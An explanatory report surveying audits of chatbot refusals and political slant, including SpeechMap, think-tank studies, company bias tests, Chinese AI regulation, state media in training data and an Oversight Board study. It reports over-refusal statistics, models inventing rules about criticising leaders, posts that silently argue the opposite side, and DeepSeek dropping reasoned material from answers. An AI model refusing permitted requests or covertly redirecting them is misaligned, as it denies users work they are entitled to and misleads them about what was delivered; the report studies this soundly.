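A developer who goes by xlr8harder started SpeechMap in April 2025 to compare how models handle subjects such as political criticism and protest, according to dev.ua's *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots*. It tests how models respond to requests to write contentious speech, and a judge model labels most answers complete, evasive or a denial. In an update covering models from early 2026, SpeechMap had 569,000 answers from 269 models. The judge had labelled 63.6% of them complete, 28.3% denials and 7.4% evasive. These figures combine old and new models, so they are a poor guide to what a current chatbot does.

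Completion rates vary widely between companies. Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral AI, completed 98.1% of the requests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 29%, or about 36% when it reasoned before answering. However, xlr8harder describes many of the prompts as "intentionally provocative, offensive or immoral", so a low score doesn't mean that Claude refuses most ordinary political requests.

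To save money, SpeechMap replaced its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and had the new judge relabel the whole collection. The change gives a rare measurement of how much the choice of judge affects the results. On a test set drawn evenly from each label, most candidate judges agreed with GPT-4o slightly less than 80% of the time. Across the full collection, about 5% of the labels changed, mostly into or out of the evasive category. The overall share of complete answers changed by only 0.14 percentage points.

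Individual models' scores changed much more. A small Microsoft model gained 10.6 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 5.9. Anthropic's company score fell from 42.9 to 39.3. A gap of a few points between two models on SpeechMap therefore means little. The judge is also now a model made by xAI, a leading competitor in the ranking, which is awkward, although SpeechMap publishes all its data and has kept the old labels for comparison.

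The most informative result for the charge against raters came from xAI's Grok 4 Fast. At release, it scored far below the company's usual level of over 90%. xAI then edited the system prompt to reduce refusals, without collecting any new rankings, and asked SpeechMap for a retest. The share of completed requests rose from 77.5% to 94.1% for the reasoning version and from 77.9% to 97.9% for the version that answers directly, which means the edit removed most of the refusals.

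### Fewer refusals and some changed positions

The Future of Free Speech repeated its test in 2025 and found that refusals had fallen to about 25%, according to a report from the American free-speech group FIRE. In a larger audit that autumn, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) sent 64 prompts to each of eight models. The team agreed on the subjects, which included the war in Ukraine, the status of Taiwan and the ban on Marine Le Pen standing for the French presidency.

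| Model | Arguments supplied (24 prompts) | Facebook posts written (40 prompts) | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 75% | 40% | 53% |

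The average model refused about 17% of the prompts. Since January 2024, compliance had risen from 36% to 73% for Anthropic, from 46% to 91% for Google and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI. The prompts had changed, so the exact gains are uncertain, but that change alone can't explain gains as large as Anthropic's and Google's. Only the two Chinese models refused questions about arguments, and only on subjects that are sensitive in China.

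Greene and Shapiro (2025) tested GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V3 in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, a separate chapter of the same report. They turned news headlines into 264 questions and asked each model for a direct answer of "yes", a direct answer of "no", and a social media post for each side. None of the models refused any request.

However, many of the posts took the wrong side. When Greene and Shapiro asked for a post based on the answer "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek each wrote one based on "yes" 22% of the time, Grok 6% and Gemini 3%. When they asked for a post based on "yes", GPT-4o took the opposite side 11% of the time, DeepSeek 13%, and Grok and Gemini 2% each. Direct answers rarely took the wrong side. The think tank's press release, *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (The Future of Free Speech, 2025), calls stance-flipping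 common and gives the 22% figure for "some models". That figure applies only to GPT-4o and DeepSeek, and only to posts that were supposed to be based on "no".

Greene and Shapiro started from news headlines rather than picking 19 controversial issues in advance. They drew 50 headlines at random from those published between 1 and 19 June 2025 by 30 news sites popular in the United States, including the New York Times, Fox News, Infowars and Russia Today. The models wrote questions from the headlines, and the researchers sorted the questions by hand into topics, mostly borrowed from an earlier study of political slant.

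Random selection guards against the suspicion that the auditors chose questions to make the chatbots look bad, but it left some topics with very few posts. GPT-4o's highest rate of changing the side of posts arguing "no" was 80%, on free speech, which was four posts out of five. Each headline produced at least four questions, so all five posts must have come from one news story. Rates on immigration were closer to the average. GPT-4o and DeepSeek changed the side of 20% of posts arguing "no" on that topic, Grok 10% and Gemini none. Some of the questions were also barely controversial, such as whether event organisers should always put safety first.

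It's unclear how much of this was unwillingness. The models were supposed to identify the arguments for a "negative" answer, then write a casual post expressing them without answering or repeating the question. One question was whether suspending a professor for comments on Gaza would infringe academic freedom. A negative answer would defend the suspension, but GPT-4o argued against the suspension. It may have refused to defend it, or it may have taken "negative" to mean disapproving of it. A similar misreading is a less plausible explanation for DeepSeek's post, which called $1.1 billion for public broadcasting "a lifeline" when it was supposed to argue against preserving the money.

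GPT-4o also classified which side each post took, and its classifications matched people's 89% of the time. Gemini's 3% is too small to interpret given that error rate. The 22% is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4o misclassified only 3% or 4% of the two models' direct "no" answers, though it may be less reliable on casual posts.

Refusals can become rarer while redirection persists, because a company can train a model to refuse less without training it to redirect less. Suppose a user requests a post attacking public broadcasting, and raters rank refusals lowest but also dislike the requested post. Training then favours some other reply, such as a softened post, an overview or a post defending public broadcasting. Audits can hide this difference if they count redirected answers as refusals. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal, whereas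 Greene and Shapiro counted refusals and changed positions separately.

No audit has shown that redirection rose as refusals fell. Redirection was already happening in January 2024, when a sixth chatbot, Cohere's Coral, often argued the opposite of what the auditors had requested. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama judged its answers unreliable and left it out of their scores.

### The companies test themselves

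OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025, a few months after the US executive order on "woke AI". Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was unclear how companies could comply with the order, and Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication to the administration's campaign. Both companies had a commercial reason to show a good score.

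OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Refusals were rare. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones.

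OpenAI wrote the test's questions, grading standard and reference answers, and tested only its own products. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested. A refusal counted as a fault only if OpenAI's own Model Spec did not justify it, so the test can show whether a chatbot breaks OpenAI's rules but not whether those rules are too strict. The published examples are all questions, so they don't test whether ChatGPT will write a one-sided essay on request.

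OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so that figure would be small even if the chatbot handled politics badly.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that is closer to the censorship complaint. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair made up of requests from opposing political sides. Many ask for persuasive essays, arguments, stories or jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

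| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Opus 4.1 refused 5% of the requests, Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, Llama 4 refused 9%, and Grok 4 refused almost none. The slightly newer Sonnet 4.6 had a completion rate of 29% on SpeechMap, so the choice of prompts can change a score greatly. Claude will probably write an ordinary partisan essay if a user asks for one, but it probably won't write something deliberately shocking.

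Anthropic handled its conflict of interest better than OpenAI did. It tested competitors, ranked two of them above its own models and released the prompts and code. But Claude ran with its usual system prompt, which Anthropic had recently updated with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic acknowledges that a system prompt can make an appreciable difference. When Phan and colleagues later ran the same test on models from 2026, Claude and GPT-5.5 tied, and no model refused more than 10% of the requests.

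Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade some of the answers. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one side got real help and the other got only a remark that the issue was complex. A company that used the more lenient grader could train a model to evade one side's requests and still report a high score for balance.

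### Where the differences between chatbots come from

Greene and Shapiro think the training data of large commercial models is unlikely to vary much, so they infer that companies' design choices explain the differences they found between the models.

The premise is plausible for English text from the web, which every developer uses. Zeff and Germain noticed that ChatGPT and Grok gave almost identically worded answers to a question about the Uyghurs, as two models trained on similar text might. But nobody outside the companies can check, since Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that none of the eight developers meaningfully disclosed their training data, and that little is known about how they instruct their raters. Training text can also affect political answers within a single company's models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that models gave more opinionated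 answers in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan, than in Simplified Chinese, which is used on the mainland. Differences in what people can publish in each script might explain that gap, whereas a company's general policy on political questions would not.

Differences in ability could also have contributed. GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 answer without reasoning first, while Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash normally reason before answering, which should help them follow a convoluted instruction. SpeechMap recorded a similar gap within one model, Grok 4.20, which completed 98.2% of requests when it reasoned and 62.6% when it didn't.

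Even so, Greene and Shapiro's conclusion is probably right, at least in part. Grok 4 Fast is better evidence for it than their own comparison, because xAI changed the instructions without changing the model. But "design choices" can mean anything from the selection of text to the system prompt, and the choice that mattered for Grok 4 Fast, its instructions, did not involve raters.

An audit of a finished chatbot cannot show whether human rankings caused a refusal, however many prompts it uses, because training on example answers or hidden instructions can produce the same refusal. The Oversight Board faced this limit after its models refused 14% of requests to criticize permissive countries and 34% of requests to criticize restrictive ones. Auditors could test the effect of the rankings directly if a company let them run the same prompts on versions of the model saved just before and just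 after it was trained on them.

Claude's reluctance to write posts may have at least one cause other than raters' tastes. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for matching written character traits. One trait reads in part, "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views", and also rules out political ads and propaganda. A model trained on that trait might well explain an argument but refuse to turn it into a Facebook post, as Claude Sonnet 4 often did. The trait can't explain why Claude 2 refused every post in January 2024 unless Anthropic was already training on something similar.

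Filters also make test results harder to interpret. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that passed some requests about biology and computer security to an older model, Opus 4.8. An auditor who didn't check which model had replied would have attributed Opus's answers to Fable. Anthropic withdrew Fable after a US government order and brought it back on 1 July with stricter security filters, which the Commerce Department had reviewed. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* reports that only a small fraction of its results changed, and that no set of prompts can reveal which limits the company chose and which the government required.

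## Comparisons across countries: state rules, training text and fine-tuning

Chatbots developed in China refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American ones do, most likely because Chinese law makes developers responsible for what their chatbots write. Foreign governments also influence American chatbots, probably through the text that companies collect for training. Human rankings may have contributed in both cases, but no comparison between countries has measured how much.

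### China's rules for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. The ban on harming the nation's image could cover almost any criticism of the government.

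The government leaves most enforcement to companies, as it already did on social media. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) explain that companies must find and remove forbidden content themselves, while the Cyberspace Administration of China monitors them and can fine them or shut them down. Under Article 17, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing. Companies must also use lawful training data and screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content.

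The regulator also checks the results. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment report that the regulator's teams audited models with a strong focus on "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. Between April and July 2025, the regulator ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. By the regulator's account, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web text, while other companies improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content.

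The same law can produce refusals through the training text, retraining, a filter or instructions to raters, so even good evidence that a Chinese chatbot refuses because of the law doesn't show which of these caused the refusals.

### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models and five American ones on 145 questions, all beginning "Please tell me about". They took the subjects from events that China had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. The subjects include the "Tank Man" of Tiananmen Square, mass detentions in Xinjiang, and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Pan and Xu held 100 conversations with each model (fewer with Ernie Bot) and asked every question once per conversation, in shuffled order.

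These are the results for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Country | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | 9% |
| Llama2-uncensored | US | 2.8% | – |
| GPT-4 | US | 2% | 10–11% |
| Llama 2 | US | 1.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 0% | 6–7% |
| GPT-4o | US | 0–0.1% | 8% |

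The American figures may be slightly low. Pan and Xu counted a response as a refusal if it was at most 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This method agreed with human judgements more than 90% of the time, but it would miss longer refusals. One refusal may also have made others more likely later in the same conversation, as happened with Anthropic's early assistant. Neither problem could plausibly create a gap this large.

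The Chinese models refused questions about democratic movements most often, followed by questions about ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans. They rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies.

Some answers were worse than refusals. A Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another response to a question about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet according to law. The percentages in the last column seem to be shares of all responses, so about a third of the answers DeepSeek did give were completely wrong. An ordinary lack of information accounts for some of these errors, since GPT-4 also failed on about a tenth of the questions. But if censors had removed most Chinese writing about Liu, the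 lack of information could itself be a result of censorship.

Pan and Xu also report that the Chinese models gave shorter answers. This is weaker evidence, because much of the difference comes from Ernie Bot's very short answers and GPT-4o's very long ones. When Pan and Xu excluded refusals, DeepSeek's answers were about as long as GPT-4's.

The study also provides a rough check on the effect of post-training. It tested Llama2-uncensored, a variant of Llama 2 that was apparently, from its name, adapted to refuse less. The variant refused 2.8% of the questions, while ordinary Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, refused 1.3%. If that training had taught Llama 2 to avoid Chinese politics, the uncensored variant should have refused less often. However, ordinary Llama 2 refused so rarely that there was hardly any avoidance to remove, and Pan and Xu ran the two models at different randomness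 settings. The comparison at least counts against the idea that RLHF makes a chatbot avoid every contentious subject.

### Language, safer questions and release dates

Decades of censorship have left gaps in Chinese training text, but this seems to explain only part of why Chinese models refuse more than American ones. To test the explanation, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. Models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. GPT-4o refused almost nothing even in Chinese, though it presumably learned from much of the same Chinese-language web.

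From the 145 questions, Pan and Xu picked out 30 on subjects that people in China can discuss or on which the government has a well-known position, including Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and the Charity Law. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these questions, and the gap with American models narrowed. If the gap were due to Chinese companies having weaker technology or different customers, their models should have done badly on these harmless questions too.

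This is good evidence against a general weakness but poorer evidence against gaps in the training text. Pan and Xu confirmed their choice of safer subjects by checking that Baidu, China's censored search engine, had information about them. A model trained on the Chinese web can learn plenty about a subject that Baidu covers well, so both explanations predict fewer refusals on these 30 questions.

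The third check used release dates. The study's version of ChatGLM, released before the Measures took effect, refused 10% of the questions, while the three later Chinese models refused between 32% and 60%. American models changed little over the same period. This pattern would fit the Measures having increased refusals, but it depends on a single model, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate. Since ChatGLM already refused more than any American model, the Measures can't explain all the avoidance.

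Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important cause, but they note that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulatory pressure caused the models' behavior. Training data and engineering choices could each have contributed.

They add in a note that the government's influence on how people communicate could affect RLHF as well as the training text. A rater who has learned not to discuss Tiananmen in public might rank a refusal first without being told to. State censorship would then cause the chatbot to avoid the topic indirectly, through human ranking.

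Some of the avoidance involved subjects that no law forbids. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Either a crude keyword filter or a reward model that had learned to penalise answers mentioning Mao could produce that refusal.

The study tested models through APIs, so it probably understates the censorship that users in China experience. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot sometimes suggested changing the topic and then erased the whole conversation.

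### State media in the training text

A government can also influence chatbots that it has no power to regulate, by publishing large amounts of text online that their developers collect for training. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines this influence in six studies, five of them about China.

Researchers compared about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted for newspapers or distributed through Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, with CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million (1.64%) of the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX shared long stretches of wording with the state's articles.

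The matching documents outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding official websites would not remove most of this material.

Companies rarely disclose what they train on, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of the same articles in commercial models. They gave versions of GPT and Claude the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

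The third study comes closest to a controlled experiment. The researchers started with the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, whose training data included very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents. One copy got government-scripted news, another got unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar subjects, and a third got ordinary web documents. The researchers then trained all the copies to answer questions, using the same English examples. GPT-4o compared their answers about Chinese politics with those of a copy trained on none of the additional documents.

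After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less. For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web text both answered that it was, while the model trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country.

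The copies differed only in the documents they were trained on, so the experiment isolates the effect of training text. It also shows that a model can acquire a political slant without raters, since nobody ranked any answers. The effect may be smaller in commercial models, whose training mixes such news articles with far more other text. In the experiment, the articles also came near the end of training, and models tend to retain more of what comes late.

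Training on Chinese articles also changed answers in other languages, most strongly in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to some extent in English. Chinese training text could therefore affect the English answers of a Chinese company's model. This makes the small difference Pan and Xu found between languages weaker evidence against training text as the cause.

Waight and colleagues then looked for the same influence in commercial models by asking identical questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated so that they couldn't tell which language each had come from. For questions about China, they judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable to China 75% of the time. For other questions the figure was 53%, roughly chance. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that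 when asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied in English that it isn't generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy.

The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The researchers asked two GPT models and two Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries' politics, in both the local language and English. Where the press was less free, the models were more likely to describe the government favourably in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or more critical.

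This is a correlation, and the countries differ in many ways besides press freedom. The researchers ruled out one alternative, that some languages produce more favorable answers in general, by asking about the United States and China in the same languages and finding no such pattern. Raters could still have had some effect. If companies collect most of their comparison data in English, answers in Turkmen would stay closer to the training text, though the slant would still have to come from that text.

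State control can also influence a model through what is missing from its training text. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* presents a classifier that distinguishes Chinese text that has been through censorship from text that has not, with 91% accuracy. With it, the researchers found signs of what they call "censorship bias" in every popular model they tested.

None of this involves a refusal, so an audit that counts refusals would miss it. The influence on chatbots may also be unintentional. Tang reports that Waight's team found no evidence that governments had tried to change what chatbots write, though the team expects them to try.

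### What DeepSeek leaves out of its answers

DeepSeek's R1 model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can check whether relevant material in the reasoning is missing from the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, ran this check on 646 topics on which the Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article. They used DeepSeek's own API and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each topic as a social issue in China.

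Twelve topics (1.9%) produced no answer. Four returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and the other eight returned a blank. For another 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning contained keywords from the prompt but the final answer contained none. Most of these topics involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action. Qiu and colleagues found neither problem with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the 9/11 attacks.

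In those 72 cases, a gap in the training text can't be the whole explanation, because R1 had already written about the subject before it answered. Either its training had taught it to drop the subject in its answer, or a filter intervened. DeepSeek's technical report doesn't settle whether there is such a filter. The 72 may also include ordinary refusals as well as answers that changed the subject, because a plain "I can't discuss this" contains none of the keywords counted.

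Qiu and colleagues also tried to identify what was missing from the other answers. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer that R1 should have produced. Compared with these replies, R1's answers more often lacked words such as "government", "objective" and "transparency". On broader themes, R1's answers more often used "innovation" and "enhance", words the researchers associate with state propaganda.

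The word counts in this second test are much less convincing evidence of suppression than the 72 missing subjects. V3 received a long piece of reasoning instead of the original question, and a chatbot given such a text may well start reviewing it. Several of the words that R1 supposedly suppressed, including "review", "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve", are common in comments on an essay.

### Requests to criticise governments

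The Oversight Board compared how the same models treat different governments. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place it picked four targets, such as a named leader and the government as a whole. It then sent ten models seven requests about each target, repeating each request five times, and collected 13,524 responses.

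The gap in refusals between restrictive places (34%) and permissive ones (14%) comes from only two of the seven requests, one for a protest flyer and one for a satirical limerick. There was no clear difference for the other five. Models declined to give a yes-or-no opinion about a government 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused more than 90% of requests to justify violence or depict it in a limerick.

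The average conceals large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks in eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

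(The Oversight Board uses shortened names. Its "Claude Sonnet 4" is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its "Claude Opus 4" is Opus 4.1.)

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash probably learned from similar text, and Google wrote the policies for both. Yet Pro refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places and Flash refused none. This fits Greene and Shapiro's inference that companies' design choices explain much of the difference between chatbots. It also shows that a company can build a model that doesn't reproduce these restrictions, though Google may not have planned the difference.

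Local law did not reliably predict which leaders the models refused to criticize. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer against President Erdoğan that the Board requested. Both refused every flyer against King Sihamoni of Cambodia. Taiwan is one of the permissive places, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, largely because of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other permissive places. No law in Taiwan explains this difference, but the dispute over Taiwan's status might, if the model had learned to treat the whole subject as delicate.

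The models did sometimes connect a refusal to the law. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests for flyers against the Thai and Cambodian monarchs, its reasoning almost always mentioned legal penalties or lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch.

The Oversight Board sent its requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal, and warns that the refusals could amount to "censorship-by-proxy". But the flyer request began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, and it gave no sign that the user was elsewhere. A model could reasonably treat the user as a protester in Bangkok who might go to prison for handing out the flyer. A rater could sincerely prefer a refusal for the same reason.

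The opinion questions give this reading some support. When models advised that there were no good reasons to join a protest in a restrictive place, 57% of their rationales mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. Models also refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and flyers are more likely to get someone arrested. But concern for the user doesn't explain Claude Sonnet 4's invented rule about political leaders, and a flyer about Taiwan's president would put nobody in danger.

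DeepSeek's models behaved differently when the subject was China. DeepSeek-V3 gave a favourable opinion of the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers, and R1 did so in 84% of its 56 answers. R1 was favourable to Turkey's authorities only 2% of the time, so it wasn't simply polite about restrictive governments. The Oversight Board ran both models on Google's servers with the filters off, so filters can't have caused these answers or the refusals in the table. The behaviour must come from the models' weights, but these results don't show which stage of training produced it.

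The Oversight Board suggests that weak associations in the training text might explain some of the differences, and that post-training more likely explains the consistent ones. Its study used only a few prompts, all in English, and tested models through an API, so people using the companies' apps may get different answers. The Board calculates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, but because the study covered only ten places, the plausible range runs from 2.8 to 27.

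Meta created the Oversight Board and funds it through a trust, and one of the ten models, Llama 4 Maverick, was Meta's. The Board commissioned an outside review and states that Meta had no role in the research. Llama 4 Maverick doesn't appear to have received special treatment, since it was among the models with a wide gap.

The Associated Press asked several AI companies about the study and got no immediate reply, according to Tang. Asare-Kyei (2026), a Board member, reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that the Board filed freedom of information requests in five countries about official pressure on chatbots, and that all five countries refused them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any government asked for the refusals that the Board recorded.

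### Asking about the bare topic

A model might refuse to write a protest flyer to prevent harm or to avoid politics. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these reasons in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* They used a language model to produce 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, based on censored tweets and on prompts likely to trigger censorship in China. They then reduced each prompt to its topic and asked seven models whether they could answer questions about it. Because a topic alone contains no harmful request, they counted any refusal as censorship.

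Refusals fell sharply when models received bare topics instead of full prompts. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 37.4% to 7%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 32.5% to 0.9%. Llama 3.1 8B and "DeepSeek R1" refused 26.7% and 11.8% of the bare topics, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these two models actively apply censorship policies.

The first of these figures is misleading because it excludes the 87% of bare topics to which Llama 3.1 8B gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies. The model clearly refused only 3.45% of all the bare topics. The second model is a Llama model with 70 billion weights that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, not R1 itself.

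A model may refuse a bare political topic because of certain words in it, as with the question about blowing up a balloon, rather than for a political reason. Yadav and colleagues also counted "I don't know" as a complete refusal, though it can be an honest answer about an obscure subject. To support their conclusion, they would need to show that models refuse bare political topics more often than equally alarming nonpolitical ones.

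The paper also interprets the fall in refusals in two opposite ways. At first it treats a large fall as a sign of censorship, because the political content must have triggered the refusals. Later it treats a small fall as a sign of censorship, because the refusals persisted when only the topic was left. Llama 3.3 70B, whose refusals fell by 97%, would rank as the most censored model under the first interpretation and the least censored under the second.

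DeepSeek's version of Llama refused 11.8% of the bare topics, while Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size refused 0.9%. Fine-tuning on R1's answers may have passed on some of R1's avoidance. But DeepSeek's version refused fewer of the full prompts than Meta's did, so it hadn't become more likely to refuse in general.

### Which causes each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What it helps to isolate | What could still explain the result |
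|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models (Pan and Xu) | The developer's country | Law, training text, example answers, raters |
| Copies of Llama 2 that read different documents (Waight and colleagues) | Training text | Little else, but the effect may differ in commercial models |
| The same model in two languages (Waight and colleagues) | The language of the training text | Less post-training in some languages |
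| DeepSeek's reasoning and its answer (Qiu and colleagues) | Withholding, as opposed to ignorance | Any stage of post-training, or a filter |
| The same model on different governments (Oversight Board) | The government concerned | Training text, post-training, concern for the user |
| A full request and its bare topic (Yadav and colleagues) | The subject, as opposed to the request | Safety training that spread too far |

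None of these studies can isolate the effect of human rankings. Only the Llama 2 experiment changed a single part of training, and it changed the text. In the other studies, human rankings either varied along with several other possible causes or stayed the same while the questions changed.

Researchers could isolate the effect of human ranking by asking people in mainland China and people in Taiwan to rank the same Chinese-language answers about Tiananmen Square, then training one copy of a model on each set of rankings. If the copy trained on the mainland rankings refused to answer more often, the raters would be the cause.

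## Surveys of raters, users and the public

When researchers ask people to rate chatbots' answers, refusals score poorly. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the companies' own raters also rate refusals poorly, because the last detailed accounts of those raters date from 2022.

### Who the raters were

OpenAI hired its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues chose them with a test. The researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers as sensitive or not, counting anything that might arouse strong negative feelings, including political content. They measured how often each candidate's labels matched theirs. Candidates also ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts and named the groups whose sensitivities they felt able to judge. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the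 researchers and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

This test favoured people who saw the same sensitivities as OpenAI's researchers. Someone who found nothing delicate in a blunt essay on immigration would have scored worse. But raters could recognise a text as sensitive without marking it down, and OpenAI told the successful candidates to put helpfulness first. It also hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them. Members of this group agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% among the tested contractors, so the test doesn't seem to have created an artificial consensus.

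Nineteen contractors answered an anonymous survey about themselves. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and roughly nine in ten had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of the group and Americans 17%. The published results don't cover political views. Young graduates in the United States tend to be liberal, but most of the respondents were not American, and it is much harder to guess Bangladeshi graduates' views on American issues such as gun control.

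In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed what five large developers had published about their raters. Anthropic's raters in 2022 all lived in the United States. About 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had degrees. Anthropic picked the most prolific workers and did not screen them for agreement.

Companies have disclosed much less since then. Chalkidis found nothing further from OpenAI about who its raters are. Anthropic says it uses several "data work platforms", and Google says it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" projects. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4.5 mentions "safety training for political persuasion tasks" but doesn't describe it. Such training could determine whether a user gets the immigration essay.

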